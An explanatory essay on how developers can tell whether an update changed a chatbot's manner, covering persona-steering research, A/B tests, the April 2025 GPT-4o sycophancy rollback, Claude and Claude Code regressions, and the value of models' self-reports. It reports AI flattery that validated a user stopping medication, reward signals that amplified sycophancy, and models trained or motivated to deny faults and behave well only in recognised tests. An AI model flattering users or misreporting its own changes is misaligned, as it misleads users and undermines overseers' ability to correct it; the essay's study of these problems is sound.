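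A low reading doesn't always mean bad behaviour, because the axis measures distance from the usual assistant, not warmth or honesty. Lu and colleagues asked Qwen to play various roles and then made a harmful request. The further the role was from the assistant end, the more often the model complied, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. But the model complied more often as a demon than as an angel, even though the two roles were about equally far from the assistant end.

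Changing a model's reading on the axis also changes its behaviour. Lu and colleagues set a minimum reading, and whenever a model's reading fell below it, they added just enough of the assistant pattern to bring it back to the minimum. This reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent on prompts designed to change the model's persona, without lowering its overall performance on four tests of other abilities.

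All three models were smaller than the leading commercial ones and answered without reasoning first. The users were simulated, so the study shows how the models reacted to such messages but not how real people would have felt about the replies.

### How people respond

In an A/B test, a company randomly gives some real users the new version of a model and leaves the rest with the old one. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, so a difference in their conversations is probably due to the version. The company can compare how often users in each group give a thumbs up, how long they talk and whether they return the next week.

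These figures measure what people do in the short term, not whether the model helped them. If someone opens a café on the model's advice, the test will usually have ended long before the café could fail. An average can also hide that many users are slightly happier while a minority are much less happy.

Collecting ratings and complaints doesn't require an experiment, but the people who send them are not a random sample. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analyses users' online discussions about ChatGPT. About 9.5 per cent expressed serious concern about sycophancy, and about 10 per cent expressed positive feelings about it or related behaviour. One user wrote that ChatGPT's sycophancy had convinced them that a project would succeed. This user eventually recognised the flattery, but people who still believe it have little reason to complain,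 so complaints can be rare when sycophancy is most effective.

A company can also study ordinary conversations without having its staff read them. In a privacy-preserving analysis, a model reads each conversation and produces a label or a short summary without personal details. Software groups similar conversations, and staff see only groups large enough not to identify anyone. The company could use this to check whether more users object to the model's tone after an update. But the model that writes the labels can make the same errors as any other grader, and staff may miss rare problems because they don't see the small groups. The method also can't detect reactions that users don't type.

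Kirgis and colleagues point out that independent researchers have to take companies' reports on usage at face value. They cite an OpenAI analysis from September 2025, which found that 70 per cent of consumer use of ChatGPT was unrelated to work. If that is right, test prompts made up only of office tasks would miss most of these conversations.

Researchers can test how a model's manner affects people by randomly assigning participants to a flattering or a neutral version and then measuring their beliefs or behaviour. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) cites a 2026 *Science* paper by Cheng and colleagues, whose title states that sycophantic AI "decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence". Prosocial intentions are intentions to act for other people's benefit, such as a plan to apologise after a quarrel, and people may not carry them out.

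*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* examines 185 real-world reports of harm. These reports help identify what kinds of harm to look for, but without a comparison group they can't establish how common the harm is or how much of it the chatbot caused. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates conversations between a sycophantic chatbot and a perfectly rational user to study a possible mechanism. The user can still develop false beliefs, so gullibility isn't necessary, but the simulation doesn't measure how often this happens to real people.

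Trials with people are much more expensive than tests of replies, though the same formula applies to both. To detect a rise from 10 to 12 per cent in the share of people who put their savings into a bad plan, researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group and would have to follow them long enough to see what they did. Few developers could do that for every update. It would be more practical to run a trial to learn which features of the replies affect people, and then track those features in every version. The developer would need to repeat the trial occasionally, because people may react differently to the same praise once they are used to it.

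## Three incidents in which developers' tests missed a change

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of their own mistakes, in which changes passed their tests and then drew complaints from users. Simon Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, compared one of OpenAI's accounts to the post-mortem an engineering team writes after an outage, except that the fault was in the model's personality. Outsiders can check the dates and complaints in these accounts, but not the internal test results.

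### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A Reddit user reported that ChatGPT had backed their decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026).

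OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which ran fixed sets of prompts on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. In A/B tests, the small number of users who received the new version seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its release tests specifically tracked it.

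Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against favourable figures and released the update because the users who tried it had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that OpenAI's announcement described changes to memory, better science and mathematics skills, and a more "intuitive" feel, but gave no detailed list of changes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the new personality but admitted that the model "glazes too much", slang for gushing praise. The official description alone would have given no information about the flattery to a human reader or to a model with that text in its context.

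OpenAI watched early usage over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That day Altman called it "too sycophant-y and annoying", according to CTV News' *ChatGPT update pulled for overly supportive behaviour*. OpenAI changed the system prompt late Sunday night to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025) reports that on Tuesday free users had the old version back, while OpenAI was still restoring it for paying subscribers. ChatGPT's manner may therefore have changed three times in less than a week, twice because the weights changed and once because the instructions did.

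### Why user approval was misleading

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reward signal, a score the model is trained to increase, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI says it believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thinks the user ratings probably amplified the shift.

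The same ratings could then have made the result look like an improvement. In the earlier example, users liked 80 per cent of the answers that praised weak business plans and 60 per cent of the critical ones. While the model praised half of the plans, its overall approval was

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70.

Once training had raised the share it praised to 70 per cent, approval became

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.74.

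An A/B test would show a gain of four points, all of it from extra praise for weak plans.

A larger test would not fix this, because more ratings would only measure approval more precisely. By the earlier formula for comparing two rates, about 2,000 ratings per version would usually be enough to detect the gain in approval. If the developer instead counted how often each version praised weak plans, about 90 replies per version would usually be enough to detect the rise from 50 to 70 per cent, but someone would first have to decide that praising weak plans was a fault worth counting.

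OpenAI's A/B tests also included side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, but flattery can raise those too. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed an excessive focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This could help with users who grow tired of praise or come to regret a decision, but not with users who remain happy with bad advice, because they would still count as satisfied.

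People liked the update in testing but ridiculed it within days of its release, possibly because users shared screenshots of the replies after the release. A compliment that pleases the person who receives it can look absurd to everyone else, and an A/B test collects ratings only from the recipients.

### Claude, August to September 2025

In early August 2025, some users reported that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) says that these reports were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. By late August, they were so frequent and persistent that Anthropic opened an investigation and found three bugs in the servers and software that run the models.

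The longest-lasting bug began on 5 August, when Anthropic's software sent some ordinary requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for contexts of up to a million tokens. This affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sent more requests to the wrong servers. The share peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31 August. On Amazon's cloud service, it peaked at 0.18 per cent.

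About 30 per cent of people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. A small share of requests can affect many people because each person sends so many. If the software had misrouted 0.8 per cent of requests at random, someone who sent 45 requests would have had a 30 per cent chance of being affected (1 − 0.992⁴⁵). In practice, the errors clustered because follow-ups to a misrouted request usually went to the same server, so some users received a series of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

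On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured some of its servers, and the error occasionally made very unlikely words likely. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions, and some code contained obvious errors. Anthropic rolled back the change on 2 September.

The remaining bug affected how the software chose each next word from the probabilities that the model had calculated. Anthropic gives both 25 and 26 August as the date of the new code. To save time, the servers used an approximate method to find the most likely words, and under some conditions this method returned completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the fault until engineers removed it, thinking they had fixed the underlying problem. Afterwards, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the code for that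 model on 4 September. It also rolled back the code for Opus 3 on 12 September after seeing similar complaints.

Anthropic had relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and initial releases to small groups. It says the evaluations didn't capture the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, if Claude made three errors and corrected them, it would still get full marks on a test that grades only the finished program, but the user would have had a worse experience. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the company didn't immediately connect them with that day's traffic change.

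Averages can also hide a fault that affects few requests. Suppose Claude normally fails 10 per cent of tasks but fails 30 per cent on the wrong servers. If 0.8 per cent of requests go to those servers, the overall failure rate rises only to 10.16 per cent. By the same formula, a developer would need about 555,000 replies from before the fault and as many from after it to detect the rise. If 16 per cent of requests were misrouted, the failure rate would be 13.2 per cent, and about 1,600 replies from each period would be enough. Comparing the two types of server directly would take only about 60 replies from each. A user whose requests kept going to the wrong server was in effect testing that server alone, so they could have had good evidence of a problem that barely changed the company's averages.

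### Claude Code, March to April 2026

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent and more forgetful. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the models. Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* quotes a post from Anthropic's developer account saying that the models themselves "didn't regress". People who used the same models directly through the API were unaffected.

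On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. Internal tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits, and Anthropic explained the change in a message inside the product. The tests had therefore detected the loss of competence, but Anthropic misjudged how users would react to it. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users kept the default, and it reversed the decision on 7 April.

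The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the context so that it can later read why it made an edit. Anthropic intended to clear the old reasoning once when a session resumed after more than an hour's pause, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, the software also cleared it on every later turn, keeping only the most recent block. Claude repeated itself, seemed to forget what it was doing and chose odd tools.

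The faulty code had passed reviews by people and software, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been left idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

This bug deleted reasoning from Claude's context rather than the whole conversation, so Claude might still have seen that it was repeating an edit or read a user's complaint about its forgetfulness. But it could not compare its current plan with a deleted one, and the remaining text may not have shown that anything was missing.

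On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to make it less wordy. The instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After the complaints, engineers used a broader set of evaluations to measure the effect of removing individual lines from the system prompt. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

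Anthropic gives no margin of error for the 3 per cent, and a team that runs many evaluations should expect some scores to fall by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because both models' scores dropped. Claude could read the brevity instruction in its context, so it could in principle have told a user about it, but the instruction contained no information about how much shorter answers would affect its code.

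The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general and inconsistent decline. Anthropic began looking into the complaints in early March but could not at first reproduce the problems in its evaluations or its own use. Users also complain when there may be no fault, so a developer who treated every wave of complaints as proof of one would have many false alarms. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that in 2023 users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber", while OpenAI denied making significant changes after release.

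### Manner and competence

The incidents differ in how much they affected the model's manner and how much they affected its competence:

| | GPT-4o, 2025 | Claude, 2025 | Claude Code, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | New weights, trained partly on user ratings | Three infrastructure bugs | Lower default effort, lost reasoning, brevity instruction |
| Main effect | Manner: flattery and excessive agreement | Competence: poor answers and corrupted text | Competence, with some effects on manner |
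| Developer's tests before release | Mostly favourable, with no test of sycophancy | Did not capture the decline | Small loss found for lower effort, none for the other two |
| Who raised the alarm | Some expert testers, then users | Users | Users |
| Time from release to repair | About 5 days | 8 to 42 days on Anthropic's own platform | 34, 15 and 4 days |

A mathematics test would not have revealed GPT-4o's flattery, and a warmth score would not have helped find Anthropic's misrouted requests in 2025.

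A model's manner and its technical performance can also affect each other. Anthropic's brevity instruction was meant to change Claude's manner, but it made Claude's code worse. Missing text made Claude Code forgetful, and users could reasonably have found it inattentive. A complaint about a model's attitude may therefore point to a technical fault, and a change that seems to concern only style may need an accuracy test.

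OpenAI's tests did detect a loss of competence when it later updated ChatGPT's manner. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-6 Luna, the model for free users, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae reports that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model, GPT-5.6 Luna. On HealthBench, a set of health questions, answers became about 12 per cent shorter on average, and the length-adjusted score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. The score on a mental health test fell from 51.73 to 48.68. The new score has a standard error of about 0.97. If the old score was equally uncertain, the drop is about 2.2 times its own standard error and probably real.

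Infobae also cites the news site Mixed, which commented that OpenAI's release note had no comparative results on flattery. The published figures therefore indicate roughly how much accuracy the new version lost, but not how much less it flatters people.

### A verbal habit that spread across versions

OpenAI has also documented a smaller change that lasted for months. After it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company checked the model's answers for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. These increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

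The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and OpenAI investigated again. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins. Its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other ChatGPT responses. OpenAI found that a reward signal meant to encourage this playful style also favoured answers that mentioned the creatures. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets it checked, answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to score higher than other answers to the same problem.

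OpenAI had applied this reward only when training the Nerdy personality, but mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without that personality. The company describes a feedback loop in which the reward made creature words more common in the model's answers, OpenAI used some of those answers as fine-tuning examples, and the examples made the words even more common. GPT-5.5 never included the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

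OpenAI retired the personality in March, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the instruction, which tells the model not to mention goblins, raccoons, trolls, ogres or pigeons unless they are clearly relevant to the user's request. An instruction can hide a habit without removing it from the weights, so a developer who wants to know whether training has fixed the problem should test the model without the instruction.

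Software can easily count the word "goblin" in millions of replies. The hard part was realising that the word was worth counting, since one goblin in one answer is harmless. If a developer compares each version only with the one before it and ignores any rise below 50 per cent, a word could become about five times as common over four versions (1.5⁴) without raising an alarm. To avoid this, the developer could also compare each version with a fixed earlier one.

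### Models used as investigators

None of these accounts describes the developer asking a model whether it had changed. The incidents show the limits of external monitoring, but they provide no evidence about self-report, such as whether GPT-4o would have admitted to flattery.

The developers did use models to examine evidence. In the goblin investigation, OpenAI used Codex to help compare training outputs with and without the creature words. Anthropic had two versions of Claude review the faulty Claude Code changes to see whether they would have caught the bug. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found it and Opus 4.6 did not. In both cases, the models worked from records that someone had given them, as an outside engineer would.

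### Changes in procedure

After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (made-up statements) as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process, planned to let some volunteers try updates early, and said it would give more weight to testers' impressions. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

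OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that in June 2025 the company withdrew an update to o4-mini within a week, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. The update was supposed to improve the length of responses. The monitoring caught the problem because OpenAI was already counting these flags.

A later mistake took longer to correct. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time for two settings of GPT-5.2 and unintentionally shortened it for a third setting, Extended, as well. It restored Extended on 4 February, 25 days later, but did not explain in its notes how it discovered the error.

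OpenAI now announces changes in tone more often. In 2026 its release notes described a more conversational GPT-5.2 in January, a more "measured and grounded" one in February, and fewer teasing phrases from GPT-5.3 in March. These short entries list improvements but no measurements or known limitations.

In response to the 2025 bugs, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, added checks for unexpected characters, and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users. The Claude Code problems still occurred the following spring. Sending test prompts to the model's servers would not have revealed a bug that appeared only when someone resumed an idle session in Claude Code.

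In April 2026, Anthropic therefore promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep measuring the effect of individual lines. It will test changes that might reduce intelligence for longer and release them gradually. More of its staff will use the public version of Claude Code, though this may not catch a bug like the one that deleted Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic missed even when testing public versions. The company credits users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples with allowing it to find and fix the problems.

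## How much weight a model's report about itself deserves

A developer who suspects that an update has changed a model's manner can ask the model, test it, or do both. The argument for relying on tests has four premises:

1. A change in presence is a difference between an earlier record and a later one.
2. The model usually lacks the earlier record, and it usually lacks a record of how people receive it.
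3. A model's account of its own tendencies is only weakly specific to that model.
4. Someone outside the model can obtain the records.

If all four premises are true, the developer should base its verdict on the records, regardless of the model's answer. One premise, the need for a comparison, follows from the definition of a change. The other three depend at least partly on how companies currently build models and products, so they could become false.

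### Where the argument could fail

However accurate its self-knowledge, a model needs a baseline to notice a change in itself. Even if it could report its current rate of praise exactly, it would need last month's rate to tell whether the rate had changed. Models that detect an injected pattern can compare it with undisturbed text, but after fine-tuning there is no undisturbed text to use for comparison.

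Models lack records of how they come across partly because nobody records some reactions, such as a user's wince, and partly because of product decisions. A company could put old transcripts, ratings and complaints into the context, and a capable model could probably analyse them well. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a system able to look up its own past behaviour could describe itself accurately without introspection.

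A model that uses an external record of its behaviour to report on itself is relying on evidence that another model could also read. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, Claude Sonnet 4 predicted models' behaviour from their records better, on average, than the models themselves did. A developer with good logs should therefore give them to whichever model analyses logs best.

Studies have found that models' self-reports are only weakly specific, with some exceptions. Models fine-tuned to be harmful rated themselves as more harmful, and GPT-4o could report preference weights that researchers had chosen at random. The form of the question also matters. Blandfort and Pawar got an average correlation of 0.04 when they asked models how often they would do something, but 0.22 when they had the models choose which of two situations was more likely to produce the behaviour.

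A model's statements can match its behaviour simply because the model has general knowledge of chatbots. Blandfort and Pawar cite several studies in which models' stated preferences predicted their behaviour, but object that none compared these predictions with ones made without consulting the model. When they controlled for how other models behaved in their own data, direct self-reports correlated with behaviour at 0.04, which is compatible with zero. Predictions from the exact test questions correlated at 0.12 (interval 0.05 to 0.20), so those answers may contain a little information about the particular model.

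Some self-descriptions may also repeat what the developer intended. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character the company wants Claude to have, including warmth, directness and honesty. Anthropic uses the document in training and warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match it. A version of Claude that had become curt could still describe itself as warm because it had learned that description in training. This is only a hypothesis, but it would help explain generic self-reports.

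When nobody can measure a model directly, Blandfort and Pawar recommend using the measured behaviour of a similar model, or asking about AI agents in general. Neither method helps detect the effects of an update. The model most similar to a new version is usually the old version, and using the old version's record to predict the new version's behaviour assumes that nothing has changed.

Some people have better access to outside records than others. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of every model it has deployed, except in extreme cases such as a legal order to delete them, so its engineers should be able to run an old version again. Ordinary users often can't. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, although developers could still use it through the API. A user who hadn't saved any conversations by then had no baseline to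 compare with later models.

External measures can fail too. OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests missed changes that users noticed. A badly chosen test can also predict a model's behaviour less well than asking the model. Blandfort and Pawar had a model invent scenarios resembling each evaluation, and measured how the tested models behaved in them. These measurements correlated with behaviour in the real evaluation at 0.14, or 0.11 when the scenario writer could see the real questions. The tested models' own predictions, based on those questions, correlated at 0.24. The invented scenarios predicted extreme acts such as blackmail much better, with a correlation of 0.56.

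A developer can find out how often an external test is wrong by using repeated runs and deliberately altered models, as Kaplan did. Finding the error rate of self-reports also requires altered and unaltered copies of the model, and someone has to measure those copies from outside. Even if a future model described its changes perfectly, its developer would need external measurements to know the descriptions were accurate.

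### What a yes or a no is worth

Suppose 10 per cent of updates change a model's presence, and the developer asks the model after each update whether it has changed. The model answers yes after 30 per cent of real changes and after 10 per cent of updates that changed nothing. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured the rates for ordinary updates.

Out of 1,000 updates, 100 change the model's presence and 900 don't. The model says yes after 30 of the 100 and after 90 of the 900, for a total of 120. The probability of a real change after a yes is therefore

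30 / (30 + 90) = 25 per cent.

The model says no after the other 70 real changes and the other 810 non-changes, so the probability after a no is

70 / (70 + 810) = 8 per cent.

If a model says it has changed, the probability that it has rises from 10 to 25 per cent. If it says it hasn't, the probability falls only to 8 per cent, because the model would usually say that whether or not anything had changed.

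Now suppose that the model wrongly says yes in only 0.1 per cent of cases without a change, or about one of the 900. A yes then means that a change is 97 per cent likely. But the model still misses 70 of the 100 real changes, so a no lowers the probability of a change only from 10 per cent to 7.2 per cent, and it would take a higher detection rate to lower it much further.

The table compares these cases with two outside tests. Both have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of the kind they measure and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. One measures only half of the kinds of change that occur. It detects the other half only by accident, 5 per cent of the time, so its overall detection rate is 42.5 per cent.

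| Source of the answer | Yes after a real change | Yes after no change | Chance of a change after yes | Chance of a change after no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report in the example | 30% | 10% | 25% | 8.0% |
| Self-report, almost no false alarms | 30% | 0.1% | 97% | 7.2% |
| Self-report, few missed changes | 95% | 10% | 51% | 0.6% |
| Outside test of every kind of change | 80% | 5% | 64% | 2.3% |
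| Outside test of half the kinds | 42.5% | 5% | 49% | 6.3% |

If the narrower test finds no problem, that is only slightly more reassuring than the model saying it hasn't changed. OpenAI was in roughly this position in April 2025, when it had favourable results from tests that did not measure sycophancy.

In the concept injection experiments, Claude Opus 4.1 identified about 20 per cent of injected concepts at best and raised no false alarms in 100 control trials. With so few trials, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. If updates behaved like injections and real changes were again 10 per cent of cases, a yes would be right 96 per cent of the time at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, but only 43 per cent of the time at a rate of 3 per cent. So even for injections, 100 control trials are too few to show how reliable a yes is, and ordinary updates may be harder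 to detect.

Asking the same model again adds little evidence, because the same weights produce every answer, so the answers aren't independent. If ten yes answers were independent, each would triple the odds of a change, and together they would make it nearly certain. But Blandfort and Pawar found that models gave consistent predictions when asked repeatedly, including predictions that were wrong.

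### A model with a reason to misreport

The calculation so far assumes that the model makes honest mistakes. Here, a model has a reason to misreport if its training, instructions or goals favour a false answer over a true one. The AuditBench models, for example, were trained to deny their concerning behaviours. A model might also have learned that developers retrain versions that admit to a fault.

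Suppose that such a model answers yes after 5 per cent of the updates that change how it comes across and after 10 per cent of those that don't. A yes then lowers the probability of a change from 10 per cent to about 5 per cent, and a no raises it to 10.5 per cent. A developer who treated each yes as a warning would investigate the updates least likely to have caused a change. A developer who knew both rates could read the answers in reverse, but the rates could be learned only from outside measurements and might shift after the next round of training.

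It is hard to tell whether a model is concealing something or doesn't know it. Blandfort and Pawar tried a list experiment, which survey researchers use for embarrassing questions. Some respondents see a list of harmless statements, and others see the same list with a sensitive one added. Each person reports only how many statements apply to them, so nobody has to admit to the sensitive one, but the difference between the groups' averages shows how common it is. When used on models, the method revealed nothing extra in the evaluations where direct questions had failed. The experiment was large enough to detect an effect, so this result favours ignorance over concealment.

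Other results look more like suppression. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models about misusing forbidden tools under pressure, the models almost always denied it, both for themselves and for any other model named in the question. Their answers about AI agents in general were more varied and more accurate. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to answer one such question with reasoning switched off, but answered it with reasoning switched on. Blandfort and Pawar think the models were withholding general knowledge about AI systems rather than private knowledge about themselves. The researchers accept that their experiments can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

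A model that hides a change when asked about it might also behave well in any test it recognises, so external monitoring can also miss the change. However, monitoring can include conversations that the model has no reason to think are tests, and readings of its activations.

### Answering "Have you changed?"

On 22 January 2026, OpenAI edited the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make its default personality more conversational. Suppose that a user writes a few days later, "You sound chattier. Have you changed?" A model with a search tool could truthfully answer:

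> OpenAI's release notes describe an update on 22 January meant to make my default tone more conversational, so that may be what you've noticed. I can't see how I answered you before then. If you paste an older reply to a similar question, I can compare it with what I'd write now.

This reply cites its source. It presents the update as a possible explanation because the release notes describe what OpenAI intended, not how this user's conversations turned out. It also tells the user what evidence would help. Without a search tool, the model could say that companies often update models under the same name and suggest checking the release notes.

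A bad reply might be:

> You're right, I have become chattier lately, and I can feel the difference. Don't worry, though, I'm just as accurate as before.

The first claim may well be true, but the model took it from the user's question. If the user had written "You sound colder", the model might have agreed just as confidently. There is no evidence for the feeling or for the reassurance about accuracy, which may do the most harm because the user could act on it. Answering "No, I'm the same as ever" would be just as unfounded.

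The model also shouldn't report that it has no information about itself. If its replies have shrunk from three paragraphs to one line during the conversation, it can compare them and report the change. It can also describe its current instructions, unless the company has told it to keep them private.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish standards that the good reply would meet. In the Model Spec, its public guide to model behavior, OpenAI (2025) asks models to be forthright about their "knowledge, confidence, capabilities, and actions", especially where a user might be surprised. OpenAI added the section "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August 2026, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists a further revision on 29 October.

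Anthropic asks Claude to say when it is uncertain or doesn't know something, and to express no more or less confidence than it has. Anthropic also rules out white lies, so Claude may not comfort someone who misses an older version of the model by saying something it knows is false about the new one.

The companies differ more over what a model may hide. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI gives the example of a business that has built a bot called Fred on GPT-4 and doesn't want users to know. If a user asks whether Fred runs on GPT-4, the approved answer is that it isn't sure. When instructions are explicitly confidential, OpenAI ranks lying about them as worse than refusing to answer but better than revealing them. Anthropic lets businesses give Claude another name and have it decline to confirm what it is built on, but Claude should never directly deny being Claude. A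 user who hears "I don't know" from a chatbot therefore can't always tell whether it lacks the information or has been told to withhold it.

Anthropic also asks Claude to try to predict its own behaviour accurately when asked. On current evidence, Claude can often do this only roughly, so Anthropic's request that it express calibrated uncertainty matters more. Anthropic writes that Claude may be uncertain whether its introspective reports reflect what is happening inside it. It also writes that models may come out of training with flawed values, "possibly without even being aware of this themselves", and gives this as a reason for human oversight. Honesty training might reduce deliberate misreporting, but wouldn't help a model report a change it can't detect.

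These documents describe goals. Guo and Wolfe (2026), two OpenAI employees, call the Model Spec a "north star" in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* and present evaluations that measure how well models follow it. The evaluations check conduct from outside the model, and a model's assurance that it follows the Model Spec would not replace their results.

### Opening an inquiry and closing one

Self-reports are worth collecting because they take almost no effort to collect. In the invented example, a developer who investigated all 120 updates with a yes answer would find 30 real changes, compared with about 12 for 120 updates chosen at random. But a developer who skipped the updates with a no answer would miss 70 of the 100 changes. The developer therefore has to run the routine tests on every update, whatever the self-report.

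A self-report is most useful for changes that no existing test covers. If the outside test that measures half of the kinds of change finds nothing, the chance of a change is 6.3 per cent. If the model still reports a change, the chance rises to about 17 per cent, assuming the model detects the untested kinds as often as the others. The true figure would probably be lower, because models and adapters tend to do worse on unfamiliar changes, but it could still justify an afternoon's work.

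To get a useful report, developers should ask the model questions that invite detail. "How do you respond when someone shows you a weak plan?" may produce a claim that an engineer can check, while "Have you changed?" can only produce a yes or a no. Developers should ask the old and new versions the same questions, from the same account, and compare the answers. If a claim about opening with encouragement appears only in the new version's answers, an engineer can give both versions weak plans and count how many of each version's replies open that way.

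A model can easily produce 20 claims about how its behaviour has changed. If the engineer tests each one with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, on average one will seem confirmed even if nothing has changed. Repeating any positive test with new prompts would remove most of these false alarms. The engineer should write the new prompts without the model's help, because a model that misunderstands its own behaviour may suggest situations in which the behaviour doesn't occur.

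The inquiry can end once a comparison has measured the change, or has found none despite being large enough to detect any change that would matter. The model's own report isn't enough, even after a repair. In experiments by Vaugrante and colleagues, the smallest GPT-4.1 model rated itself as almost back to normal after retraining, though most of its harmful behaviour remained.

Some reports can't be fully tested. If a model reports feeling less curious than before, an engineer can count how often each version asks users questions. The count doesn't measure feelings, but it can show whether the model comes across as less curious, which is what a developer monitoring presence needs to know.
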